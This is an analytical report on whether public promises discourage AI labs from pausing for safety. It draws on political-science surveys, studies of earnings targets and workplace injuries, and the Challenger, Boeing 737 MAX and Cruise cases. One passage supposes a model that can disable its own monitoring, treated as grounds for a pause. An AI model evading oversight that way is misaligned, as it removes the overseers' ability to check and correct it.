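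A lab that pauses could face a similar loss of trust. But the chief executive in the story stopped to save the company money, and someone who stops to protect the public might look more benevolent than someone who carries on. The sums were also tiny, and the participants had no investment in the company. A shareholder whose savings depend on the lab would have more reason to care whether the decision was right.

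People with management experience are harder to recruit for such work, but Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers. They found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one. So managers' reactions to a warning may depend partly on what happened the last time they stopped something.

### Leaders who back down

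Dorison and colleagues got the idea for their experiments from executives on a training course, who insisted that abandoning a commitment is politically damaging, especially in diplomacy. Political scientists were already testing that claim with surveys. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) asked Americans about an imaginary foreign crisis. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to use force and then backed down. The United States did not fight in either version, so any difference in approval of the president came from the threat.

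Tomz found that people penalised the president for backing down in a wide range of conditions. The penalty grew as the threats escalated, and it remained after he accounted for people's views on the policy itself. Respondents who explained their disapproval mentioned inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence. This is the best evidence that an audience can punish a broken commitment as well as a disappointing result. If the pattern holds for labs, a lab that has set dates for its promises and signed up customers should face a larger penalty for pausing than one that has made only a vague forecast.

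But a leader considering backing down also has to think about what happens if they don't. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz did not compare the penalty for an empty threat with the penalty for going to war. Trager used two large survey experiments to measure presidential approval after every outcome, including war. The same comparison matters for a lab. Suppose pausing would lower a lab's public approval by 15 points and an accident would lower it by 40. A lab that cared only about approval should then pause if doing so cut the chance of an accident by more than 37.5 percentage points. Taking harm to people into account would lower that threshold.

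Survey respondents may also dislike the original commitment. Kertzer and Brutger's 2016 experiment separated the penalty for being inconsistent from the penalty for making the threat. Someone who thinks a president should never have threatened war will disapprove of an empty threat, but wouldn't be pleased to see it carried out either. Likewise, people who regard promises of universal wealth as hype may think badly of a lab whether or not it pauses. Their disapproval shouldn't count toward A, because the lab can't avoid it by carrying on.

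Historical cases support the theory less than the surveys do. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked at crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which leaders' fear of being punished for inconsistency mattered much. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished its leader simply for failing to carry out a threat. The 1956 Suez crisis had the clearest ultimatum, but they concluded that the leader backed down without such punishment. When the public did punish a leader, it had usually wanted a tough policy before the leader said anything.

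Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so the largest penalties never appear in the record. That is possible, and it would also explain why lab leaders hedge their promises. But Snyder and Borghard object that leaders do sometimes back down, and researchers can observe what happens to them. They also suspect that the surveys exaggerate the penalty, because a short story about a broken threat may draw more attention to the inconsistency than ordinary news coverage does.

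The historical evidence suggests that audiences care mainly about whether they like the policy. If so, people who feared a model would welcome a pause whatever the lab had promised, while a customer like the hospital in the earlier example would resent it. A promise would matter mainly by leading customers to make plans like the hospital's. These surveys can't capture that slower process, because respondents read about the threat and the retreat within a few minutes.

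AI labs' promises also fall outside the usual subject of this research. Snyder and Borghard note that work on audience costs generally deals with specific threats made during a crisis, rather than commitments made well in advance, and usually treats threats differently from promises. An abundance promise is typically a forecast made years ahead, and a short pause need not contradict it.

### New information as an excuse

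A lab that pauses will probably say that it has learned something new. Levendusky and Horowitz tested a similar excuse in surveys of Americans, published in 2012. In the surveys, a president made a threat and did not carry it out, and in some versions he could point to new information that made backing down sensible. In a 2009 draft described by Snyder and Borghard, Levendusky and Horowitz found that the penalty for backing down shrank dramatically when the president could shape how the public saw the crisis. His control over what people learned early on mattered most.

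Real leaders have used this excuse. The Reagan administration threatened Nicaragua over a supposed delivery of Soviet fighter aircraft, then dropped the threat when it realised that the aircraft weren't coming. Snyder and Borghard argue that if leaders can avoid audience costs this easily, those costs matter in far fewer situations than the theory implies.

A lab is in some ways well placed to do the same. It usually tests a model before outsiders can, so it can choose how to present the evidence. It could announce, for example, that the model can disable its own monitoring, which no one could have expected the lab to know when it made its promises. The surveys suggest that people would then be less inclined to see the pause as a breach of trust.

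However, investors might not react like survey respondents. A respondent has no reason to doubt the new information in a made-up story, but an investor may suspect that the lab is pausing because of an ordinary technical failure. Control over the evidence helps a president shape opinion, but it could make a lab harder to believe. Outside evaluators who had seen the same test would reduce that suspicion, though the lab would give up some control over the evidence.

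Even an excuse that investors fully believe could be expensive for a lab. News that aircraft aren't coming removes the reason for a threat without raising other doubts. News that a model can disable its monitoring gives the lab a good reason to stop, but it also raises doubts about whether the next model will be safe to sell, and in the earlier valuation example doubts about growth did far more damage than delay. The new information might therefore reduce the penalty for inconsistency but cause a larger loss by raising those doubts. Surveys about presidents are little help in estimating that loss, because voters don't hold shares that a change in foreign policy could devalue in the same way.

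A more direct experiment would show professional investors the financial accounts of an invented lab. Half would also read its leader's promises of abundance. Within each half, some would learn that the lab had released its next model on time, and others that it had withheld the model after a failed safety test. All would then value the company. If the pause reduced the valuation by 10% among investors who had read the promises and by 6% among the rest, the promises would account for the extra four percentage points. This design would still leave out the contracts and data centres that a real promise can lead to over several years.

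## Data on companies with public targets

Companies listed on a stock exchange are publicly measured against a target every three months. Analysts forecast each company's earnings per share, investors treat the average forecast as a target, and the published results show to the cent whether the company reached it. Economists can therefore study what thousands of companies that came close to missing a target sacrificed to reach it. These targets are much smaller and nearer than a promise of abundance, so the comparison with AI labs is loose. But the companies had real money at stake, unlike most participants in the experiments.

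### What executives say they would sacrifice

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20. When asked about a company that was near the end of a quarter and looked likely to miss its target, about 80% of the executives at listed companies said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value, while only 8% said they would change their accounting assumptions.

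Another question works almost like an experiment. A company whose capital costs 12% a year should start a project that returns 16%, but the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expect $1.90 a share. The executives estimated how likely their company would be to start the project at four different levels of earnings before that reduction. Some of their companies gave analysts a lot of guidance (the company's own forecasts of its results), and others gave little.

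| Effect of the project on earnings per share | All listed companies | Listed, little guidance | Listed, much guidance | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 to $1.90 (still meets target) | 80% | 81% | 79% | 79% |
| $1.90 to $1.80 (now misses) | 59% | 64% | 56% | 63% |
| $1.80 to $1.70 (misses by more) | 55% | 61% | 52% | 53% |
| $1.40 to $1.30 (misses by far more) | 52% | 55% | 51% | 46% |

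The project is equally good in every row, so the fall from 80% to 59% must come from the target. This establishes the target's effect on what executives say they would do, but not on what they actually do. Only about a tenth of the people Graham and colleagues approached replied, and some respondents may have repeated what they learned at business school. But executives had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to waste money.

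The guidance columns give the closest test of whether a public forecast makes it harder to change course. When the project would cause a miss, companies that gave much guidance became 23 points less likely to accept it, compared with 17 points for those that gave little. But companies choose whether to give guidance, and those that do tend to have more analysts and faster sales growth, either of which could explain the gap.

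Private companies gave similar answers to listed ones, which suggests that the stock market is not the only source of pressure to meet earnings targets. The survey included only 46 private companies, though, and the question was artificial for them because analysts seldom follow them. About 70% of the private companies said that meeting earnings targets helped them avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, compared with 27% of the listed ones. A lab that stays private but borrows heavily may face similar pressure.

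The last row surprised Graham and colleagues, who had expected executives to care less about another 10 cents if their company was already 50 cents short. Most executives, however, became no more willing to accept the project. If lab leaders think the same way, having disappointed investors once won't make a lab's next pause any easier.

An earnings target doesn't discourage every kind of pause. Delaying a training run could reduce this quarter's costs if the lab can avoid paying for the idle computers, so an executive who is short of a target might welcome the delay. Withholding a finished model is worse for earnings because the lab has already spent the money and now loses the sales. A lab can cut safety testing, like maintenance, without investors noticing, and may not suffer the consequences until much later.

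Executives seem to know that public statements can constrain them later. Many told Graham and colleagues that they try to "under-promise and over-deliver", and most guide analysts to a figure below their internal target. They also avoid starting to publish forecasts they may be unable to continue. A finance chief this cautious would be unlikely to predict publicly that AI will end disease.

### How investors react to a miss

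About 81% of the executives said they avoid missing a target because a miss creates uncertainty about the company's prospects, and 60% said outsiders might suspect hidden problems. One compared a miss to seeing a cockroach, because people assume hundreds more are behind the walls. Investors believe that a healthy company can usually find an extra cent or two, so they take a miss as a sign that the company has nothing in reserve.

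Skinner and Sloan found in 2002 that the stocks of companies with high expected growth fall disproportionately far after disappointing earnings, a pattern investors call the torpedo effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed its target for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent.

A fall that large makes sense only if investors changed their expectations about the future. In the earlier valuation example, the lab would lose 22% of its value if investors lowered their expected growth rate from 8% to about 7.4%. For the slower-growing company to lose as much, they would have to lower its rate from 3% to about 1%.

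The timing of these falls is good evidence that the results caused them, since share prices move within hours of an announcement. It is weaker evidence that investors punish companies for the miss itself, because investors also learn about sales and costs from a miss, and a company may announce other bad news on the same day.

A promise of abundance in the 2030s is more likely to affect a lab by raising its share price than by setting a quarterly target it could miss, since analysts don't publish quarterly forecasts of abundance. Once the price has risen, investors may read a great deal into an ordinary quarter's results. A six-week pause that pushed some sales into the next quarter could then be costly, even if everyone still believed the forecast of cures.

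The executives also said that investors are more forgiving if a company can confirm its full-year forecast, or if other measures suggest that the business is doing well. A lab that could show a full order book during a pause would therefore have a better chance of persuading investors that demand was not the problem.

### Injuries at companies that just met their targets

Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied safety directly in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*. They used injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, collected from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they linked each factory or warehouse to its parent company's accounts, leaving out financial firms and regulated companies. This gave them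 more than 35,000 observations, each covering one workplace for one year, from 868 companies.

They then sorted the parent companies into four groups:

- those that beat the analysts' forecast by more than two cents a share;
- those that met it or beat it by up to two cents;
- those that narrowly missed;
- those that missed by a lot.

Companies in the second group, which land just above their target, are more likely to have strained to reach it, and earlier research had found that they manage their earnings more often. A company far above its target has no need to cut corners, and one far below has little hope of reaching it.

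The median injury rate was 4.24 cases per 100 employees in the group that just met the forecast and 3.69 in the other groups. A workplace with 1,000 employees would have five or six more injuries a year at the higher rate. These injuries needed professional medical care or time off work. After allowing for other differences between companies, Caskey and Ozel estimated the increase at roughly 12%.

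Two patterns suggest how it happened. Among companies that just met the forecast, injuries were more common where each employee produced more, which is consistent with faster work or longer hours. Injuries were also more common at companies that had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending. This spending includes training and supervision, but companies don't report safety spending separately, so nobody can check whether safety budgets fell.

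Companies were not assigned to these groups at random. Those that beat their targets comfortably had fewer injuries, which is evidence against one alternative explanation, that strong demand might make a factory busier and also lift its parent just over the target. Strong demand should have produced even more injuries at companies that beat their targets comfortably. It is harder to correct for the fact that the groups depend on results. Companies that narrowly missed were probably under pressure too, so the study may partly measure whether cutting corners helped a company meet its target.

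Caskey and Ozel also found that the link between targets and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised the cost of insurance more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Companies under pressure seem to protect their workers better when injuries cost the company more.

The same may be true of AI labs, which might otherwise not count harm to outsiders in L. Governments could counter some of the pressure by making labs liable or by refusing contracts to labs with bad safety records.

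Later studies that UCLA Anderson Review describes point the same way:

- Thomas, Yao and colleagues (2022) found that US companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings targets than when they were far above or below them.
- Raghunandan (2021) found that companies that just met or beat forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to commit wage theft, such as refusing to pay for overtime.
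- Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that easy travel from headquarters usually went with fewer violations at a workplace, but with more when managers were under pressure to meet earnings expectations.

The last result is a reason for caution about relying on senior managers to enforce safety, since they may also bring pressure to meet earnings targets. Debt seems to have a similar effect to those targets. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found higher injury rates at companies that were short of cash or had taken on more debt. Another study found that injury records improved for two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies, perhaps because a buyer who plans to sell the company again wants a clean record.

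Attention from investors isn't always harmful, though. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, especially where corporate governance was weak or unions were scarce. Their managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Apparently, analysts can encourage carelessness by setting targets, but can also discourage it by asking questions. If so, a lab's investors might make a pause easier by asking about safety tests as often as they ask about revenue.

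These companies let standards slip a little, but none of them had to decide whether to stop. Perhaps nobody chose to lower the standards, since Caskey and Ozel suggest that people under pressure lose sight of safety. Something similar could happen at a lab before anyone considered a pause. If staff shorten the tests on a new model to meet a launch date, they may never find the fault that would have justified withholding it.

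### What changes when a company lists its shares

A company gains a large new audience when it goes public, but comparing it before and after can be misleading. Many companies list just after a breakthrough and would probably have become less inventive anyway. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, therefore compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew.

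Withdrawal might also reflect a company's prospects, so Bernstein used chance movements in the stock market. A company is more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls in the weeks after it files, but a brief fall should have little direct effect on the quality of the company's research several years later. So if companies that filed before a rise later did less inventive work than those that filed before a fall, listing was probably the cause.

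Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that Bernstein's study covered nearly 2,000 technology companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. Bernstein measured patent quality by how often later patents cited each patent. Average quality fell by about 40% in the five years after a company listed, but did not fall at companies that stayed private. Inventors at listed companies became about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new people and buying outside technology.

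This is stronger evidence of causation than the injury study. But almost a third of the withdrawals came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, and a crash that severe may have affected research in other ways. Comparing companies that filed in the same year reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

Patent quality is also a poor guide to whether a company would stop for safety. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) offers a more useful clue. It describes a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in which companies introduced more innovations after listing on the stock market, but less groundbreaking ones. A lab that changed in the same way might be less tempted by a dangerous leap in capability. But it would also have more launches planned, so it would disappoint more customers if it withheld a model.

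In 2015, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist matched listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, and found that the listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities. The gap was concentrated in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, which suggests that shareholder pressure was responsible. Matching can't rule out other differences between listed and private companies.

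Both studies describe companies that invest too little for the long term. The leading AI labs have a reputation for the opposite, because their investors are funding huge spending now in the hope of profits much later.

### When investors pay for a distant future

The economist Steven Kaplan doubts that listed companies are generally short-sighted. In a 2018 paper, he pointed out that critics had made this complaint for decades. If companies had been sacrificing their future all that time, their profits should eventually have suffered, but US corporate profits were high. Investors also pay high prices for young companies that have yet to make money, which they would hardly do if they cared only about the next quarter.

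This is good news for a lab that wants to pause, because investors who are waiting for profits in the 2030s should be able to tolerate a six-week delay. But Kaplan's evidence concerns shareholders' wealth, which can grow while workers get hurt, so it is compatible with the 12% rise in injuries.

Patient investors can create a different problem if they pay too much for shares. The financial economist Michael Jensen described it in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005). He called shares overvalued when the company can't, except by luck, perform well enough to justify their price. A chief executive who admits this will see the price fall and probably take the blame, so it is tempting to make the company look worth its price, first by cutting useful spending or buying other companies with the inflated shares, and eventually perhaps by fraud. Each step postpones the fall and makes it bigger.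 A takeover, one of the usual remedies for bad management, doesn't help because nobody can profit by buying an overpriced company and running it honestly.

Suppose investors value the lab in the earlier example at $1,000 billion because they expect 8% growth, but its leaders privately expect 7% and so think it is worth $667 billion. A six-week pause would cost only $11 billion in delay, but it might lead investors to ask questions that wipe out the $333 billion difference. Leaders who honestly expect 8% have much less to fear, because later results should restore any value lost in the pause. Jensen's account therefore implies that leaders who doubt their own promises would fear a pause most.

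Jensen supported the argument mainly with cases such as Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Cases chosen because they ended badly can't show how often overvaluation leads to such behaviour. It is also very hard to tell at the time whether shares are overvalued, and a promise about the 2030s makes it harder. An executive can explain away a bad quarter as a delay on the way to abundance, so a vague promise may protect the share price for years.

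Founders who control their companies might be freer to ignore these pressures. Bernstein's study offers indirect evidence. According to Andrews, it found that the quality of innovation fell much more after companies went public if their chair and chief executive were different people. A chief executive who also chairs the board is usually better protected from shareholders. But companies aren't randomly assigned their boards, and chairing the board is weaker protection than controlling most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

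The executives' survey is less encouraging, because companies whose insiders owned more of the shares were no more willing to accept the good project if it meant missing the target. They were slightly less willing, at 58% against 62%, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Large owners can resist other shareholders, but they also lose the most money when the share price falls.

A founder whom shareholders can't remove can withhold a model that they want released, but can also release one despite objections from investors who think it is too dangerous. The founder may be more likely to release it after spending years telling the public how much good it will do.

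## Programmes that went on despite warnings: the Space Shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise robotaxis

Investigators have reconstructed decisions in three programmes that carried on after warnings: NASA's Space Shuttle, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and the robotaxis of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). These accounts, often based on internal emails and sworn testimony, can show how a promise entered a particular decision, which averages across thousands of companies can't. In each case, someone attached a number or a firm condition to a promise, and other people made plans around it. Each case can also be explained well without the promise.

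### The Space Shuttle

NASA advertised the Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft that first flew in 1981, as a way to make space flight "routine and economical". Both claims depended on flying often. One early plan called for a mission a week, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the loss of Challenger and its seven crew on 28 January 1986. NASA cut that target several times, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) describes a December 1985 launch schedule under which NASA would reach that rate as early as 1987. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, which strained its staff and equipment, and it probably couldn't have flown the 15 planned for 1986.

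By then a lot of people needed the Shuttle to fly on time. In 1982 President Reagan made it the main launcher for military and civilian government missions, and private companies booked space for their satellites. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints the commission's view that this reliance on one vehicle created "relentless pressure" to fly more. NASA also used the Shuttle to argue for its next project, a space station. In 1983 the agency's head, James Beggs, told an interviewer that work on the station could start at any time because the Shuttle was "now operational", though the commission later considered it still experimental.

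This is close to the cycle van Lente described, in which other people turn a broad promise into requirements with deadlines. The promise of "routine" space flight became a requirement to carry a particular satellite on a particular mission in a particular month. When one mission's engines shut down on the launch pad, NASA moved its commercial cargo to the next flight to satisfy more customers. A manager told the commission that the next three or four flights all slipped as a result.

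The schedule also used up time and money that NASA needed for safety:

- Some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned lift-off on 6 January 1986.
- NASA had put off buying spare parts. Technicians took 45 of the roughly 300 parts they needed for Challenger's last mission from other shuttles.
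- Crews were running out of time to train. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that later in 1986 someone would have had to insist on a delay for that reason, which had never happened before.
- Managers held the main readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so they couldn't consider what that flight would reveal. Inspectors later found erosion in an O-ring, one of the rubber seals in its booster rockets.

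Erosion of the seals was a known problem. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had asked to close the matter in NASA's tracking system while it was still trying to fix it. According to AmericaSpace, one investigator told its managers, "you're closing it out because you don't want to be bothered". The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA that cold weather could stop the seals from working and advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and a seal failed during the launch.

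The engineers were asking for a pause of a few days at most, and no rival was about to overtake NASA. Under the earlier decision rule, NASA should have paused even if the chance of a disaster was small, because it had so little to lose by waiting. So the managers either thought one more slipped launch would be very damaging or thought the chance of a disaster was tiny.

The evidence that the schedule decided the launch is fairly weak. Everyone who had a key role in the decision testified under oath that nobody outside had pressed them to launch. The commission concluded only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". NASA also stopped for other faults in the same period. In 1985 it cancelled a mission days before launch because the satellite on board had a fault, and the cancellation disrupted several later missions. After a shuttle burst a tyre on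 landing in Florida that April, NASA suspended landings there until it had made improvements. That stop was partial and less disruptive, because shuttles could land in California instead.

The faults in the satellite and the tyre were obvious, but managers could argue about whether cold would make the seals fail. Schedule pressure may therefore have worked by changing how they interpreted an ambiguous warning. That would fit the experiments in which people who had started a course of action judged new information in a way that favoured continuing.

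The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered the best-known rival account. She argued that engineers and managers gradually came to accept seal damage that the original design did not allow, because shuttles with such damage had come home safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that managers had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. It requires repeated flights without disaster, but could happen without a promise of 24 flights a year. A lab could likewise come to accept odd behaviour in testing if several of its models showed it and caused no harm after release.

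The two accounts are compatible, since a crowded schedule leaves less time to ask why a seal is eroding, but they suggest different remedies. A lower flight target would relieve schedule pressure, whereas gradual acceptance of damage calls for limits that engineers set in advance and can't relax flight by flight. A third, simpler explanation is the absence of safety staff. The commission found that nobody invited a safety representative to the telephone conference and that none sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown.

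NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles before without causing a disaster, which closely fits Vaughan's account. But the board that investigated the loss also found that NASA had held to a fixed launch date for a section of the International Space Station, and that this may have subtly influenced how managers dealt with an earlier foam strike. By then nobody was still promising a flight a week, and the pressure came from this one deadline.

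### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. Many airlines already flew the previous model, the 737 NG, and Boeing told them that their pilots could move to the MAX after a short course on a computer, without time in a flight simulator. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines that if its pilots couldn't fly the two models interchangeably for any reason, Boeing would pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered and cover some of the training costs. In July 2014 Boeing announced publicly that NG pilots would need no simulator course. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had the power to decide this, did not do so for another two years.

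These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee calculated that Boeing could have owed Southwest nearly $400 million. That figure appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy, and without them it would be about $280 million. The penalty of $1 million per aircraft was also small, at roughly 1% of the price of a 737, based on Lion Air's 2011 order. The Indonesian airline ordered 230 of them for $22 billion, or about $96 million each.

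The promise probably mattered more because so many airlines had planned around it. Even in January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 pilots who flew the 737. Training them all on it could have taken years. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee that a simulator requirement would have delayed the aircraft's entry into service and obliged Boeing to compensate the airlines.

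Boeing's staff treated the training goal as a limit on the design. The committee found that the goal discouraged them from including a synthetic airspeed indicator, which gives pilots a backup estimate of their speed. In March 2014 an employee worried that some new cockpit warnings might lead the FAA to require more training, and wrote, "We told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B training". Level B is the FAA's category for training without a simulator. When a colleague doubted that younger pilots would find one manual technique intuitive, Mark Forkner, a senior Boeing pilot who dealt with the FAA on training, agreed that this was "probably true" but called it "the box we're painted into".

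The most serious consequences involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable at times. According to the summary of a 2013 meeting, emphasising that MCAS was new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Boeing instead described it as an addition to an existing system, and most MAX pilots didn't know about MCAS.

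Boeing had warnings about MCAS and about the training plan. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will react within four seconds. Boeing didn't give the FAA the test result. CBS News reported that in 2016 an engineer who had watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked about repeated activations, and another employee questioned the system's reliance on a single sensor.

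In May 2015 the FAA group responsible for training wrote that it disagreed with Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator, and it listed six systems that might require one. MCAS was not on the list, because Boeing's description had given the group little reason to worry. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft. The group, which didn't learn of the change until after the first crash, approved training without a simulator in August 2016.

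On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. The FAA issued an emergency warning to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in much the same way, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

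Competition explains part of this even without the promise. A manufacturer competing with Airbus for orders will want to keep training cheap whatever contracts it has signed, and the FAA's training group noted that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training to save their customers money. Leverkuhn and the chief engineer, Michael Teal, also told the committee that they were largely unaware of the Southwest contract. If that is true, the penalty can't have influenced them directly, though the promise could still have reached them as a design goal.

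Both men said the goal was about safety, since a pilot may fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon and shouldn't have to remember which one it is. That is a sensible reason to make the aircraft behave alike, but a weak reason to say little about a system that could take over the controls. Teal also said he didn't recall MCAS being a concern for training, although an email he sent in 2013 listed a change caused by MCAS among the risks to the training goal.

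The simulator promise explains why Boeing's engineers avoided features that might require extra training, and several of them gave it as their reason at the time. It doesn't explain why Boeing kept quiet about a faulty cockpit alert. In 2017 the company learned that the alert, which should have told pilots when two sensors disagreed, wasn't working on most MAX aircraft. It kept delivering them without telling airlines or the FAA and planned to fix the fault in 2020. Boeing may simply have been bad at sharing unwelcome facts, and the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, but neither secrecy nor weak supervision explains why engineers tried to avoid extra training in particular.

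The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft's approval had complied with the rules. The emails are harder to dispute because Boeing employees wrote them years before either crash.

### Cruise robotaxis

On 6 October 2021, GM (2021) told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the 2020s. GM's total revenue was then about $140 billion a year, and the company planned to double it by 2030. Cruise's potential revenue was equal to more than a third of the planned increase. The announcement included the usual legal warning that such statements were not guarantees.

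No contract entitled anyone to the $50 billion, but GM's shareholders had reason to expect rapid growth. Cruise was also spending about $2 billion a year more than it earned. In *On GM & Cruise* (2023), Riggs, an academic who studies self-driving cars, thought the forecast probably assumed that Cruise would expand at full speed. A short halt in 2023 would still have left more than six years to reach the target.

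*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes how the warnings built up over several months. San Francisco's emergency crews complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or got in the way at emergencies. In August 2023 a state regulator nevertheless allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge the general public for rides. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limited the number of cars Cruise could operate. Cruise kept expanding within that limit and planning launches in Los Angeles and other cities.

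On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and, a twentieth of a second later, began to pull out of the traffic lane without waiting for advice from Cruise's remote staff. The robotaxi dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

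The manoeuvre was meant to make the road safer. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to move aside so quickly because the public and the city had criticised them for blocking traffic. If so, Cruise's response to that criticism contributed more directly to the woman's injuries than its forecast to investors did.

Cruise kept its cars on the road after the crash. Its leaders cited the company's overall safety record and called the event extremely rare, with some justification, since it was the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. But they knew by the next morning that the car had moved off with a woman underneath it. They could have paused partially by putting human safety drivers back in the cars while engineers found out why this had happened.

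The company mainly wanted to show that the other driver had caused the accident. It showed journalists a video that stopped before the dragging, and in its first meetings with state and federal regulators it played, or tried to play, a full video without pointing out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California. Cruise stopped operating on public roads for months, its chief executive and many other leaders lost their jobs, and it cut 24% of its staff. Koopman thinks the DMV may have acted more because it felt deceived than because of the crash itself. If so, a voluntary halt with full disclosure might have harmed Cruise much less.

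The main explanation that doesn't involve the revenue forecast is bad management. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators, and filed the firm's report with the state (Cruise, 2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" mentality. GM accepted that diagnosis, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). There was certainly confusion, since contractors who monitored the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning (*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, 2024).

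Quinn Emanuel did not blame revenue targets, but it wasn't asked to look at them. It was investigating what Cruise had told officials, and left the safety of Cruise's cars and operations to others. The firm mentioned that the bad publicity came while Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco, and that executives felt "under siege". This is slight evidence that growth plans made them defensive, but it doesn't connect those plans to the $50 billion.

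GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). Cruise had made more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 and earned less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Waymo was meanwhile expanding to more cities, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

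GM abandoned a forecast of $50 billion a year three years after making it, which is good evidence that a large, distant forecast doesn't prevent a company from stopping. But GM stopped to save money, after a regulator had forced a long halt. It might have found a voluntary pause for safety much harder in the summer of 2023, when Cruise was growing and some investors still thought the forecast was attainable.

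### Vague and specific promises

| | Space Shuttle | 737 MAX | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| General vision | Routine, cheap space flight | An efficient new 737 that NG pilots could fly | A huge business in driverless taxis |
| Most specific promise | Named cargo on dated flights | No simulator training, with $1m an aircraft at stake | Potential revenue of $50bn a year by about 2030 |
| Who could object to a failure | Satellite owners and government users | Southwest and other airlines | GM's shareholders |
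| Evidence that the promise affected safety | Strong for training and spare parts, weak for the launch decision | Strong, in staff emails | Very little |

Boeing's promise to airlines was more specific than Cruise's promise about 2030 revenue, and it had a clearer effect on safety decisions. A Boeing engineer could see that a new cockpit warning might break the promise, and could leave it out for that reason. An engineer at Cruise could not tell whether a more cautious response to collisions would affect revenue in 2030. When a promise is that vague, staff can't easily see which precautions would break it, so they remain free to take almost any precaution they can afford.

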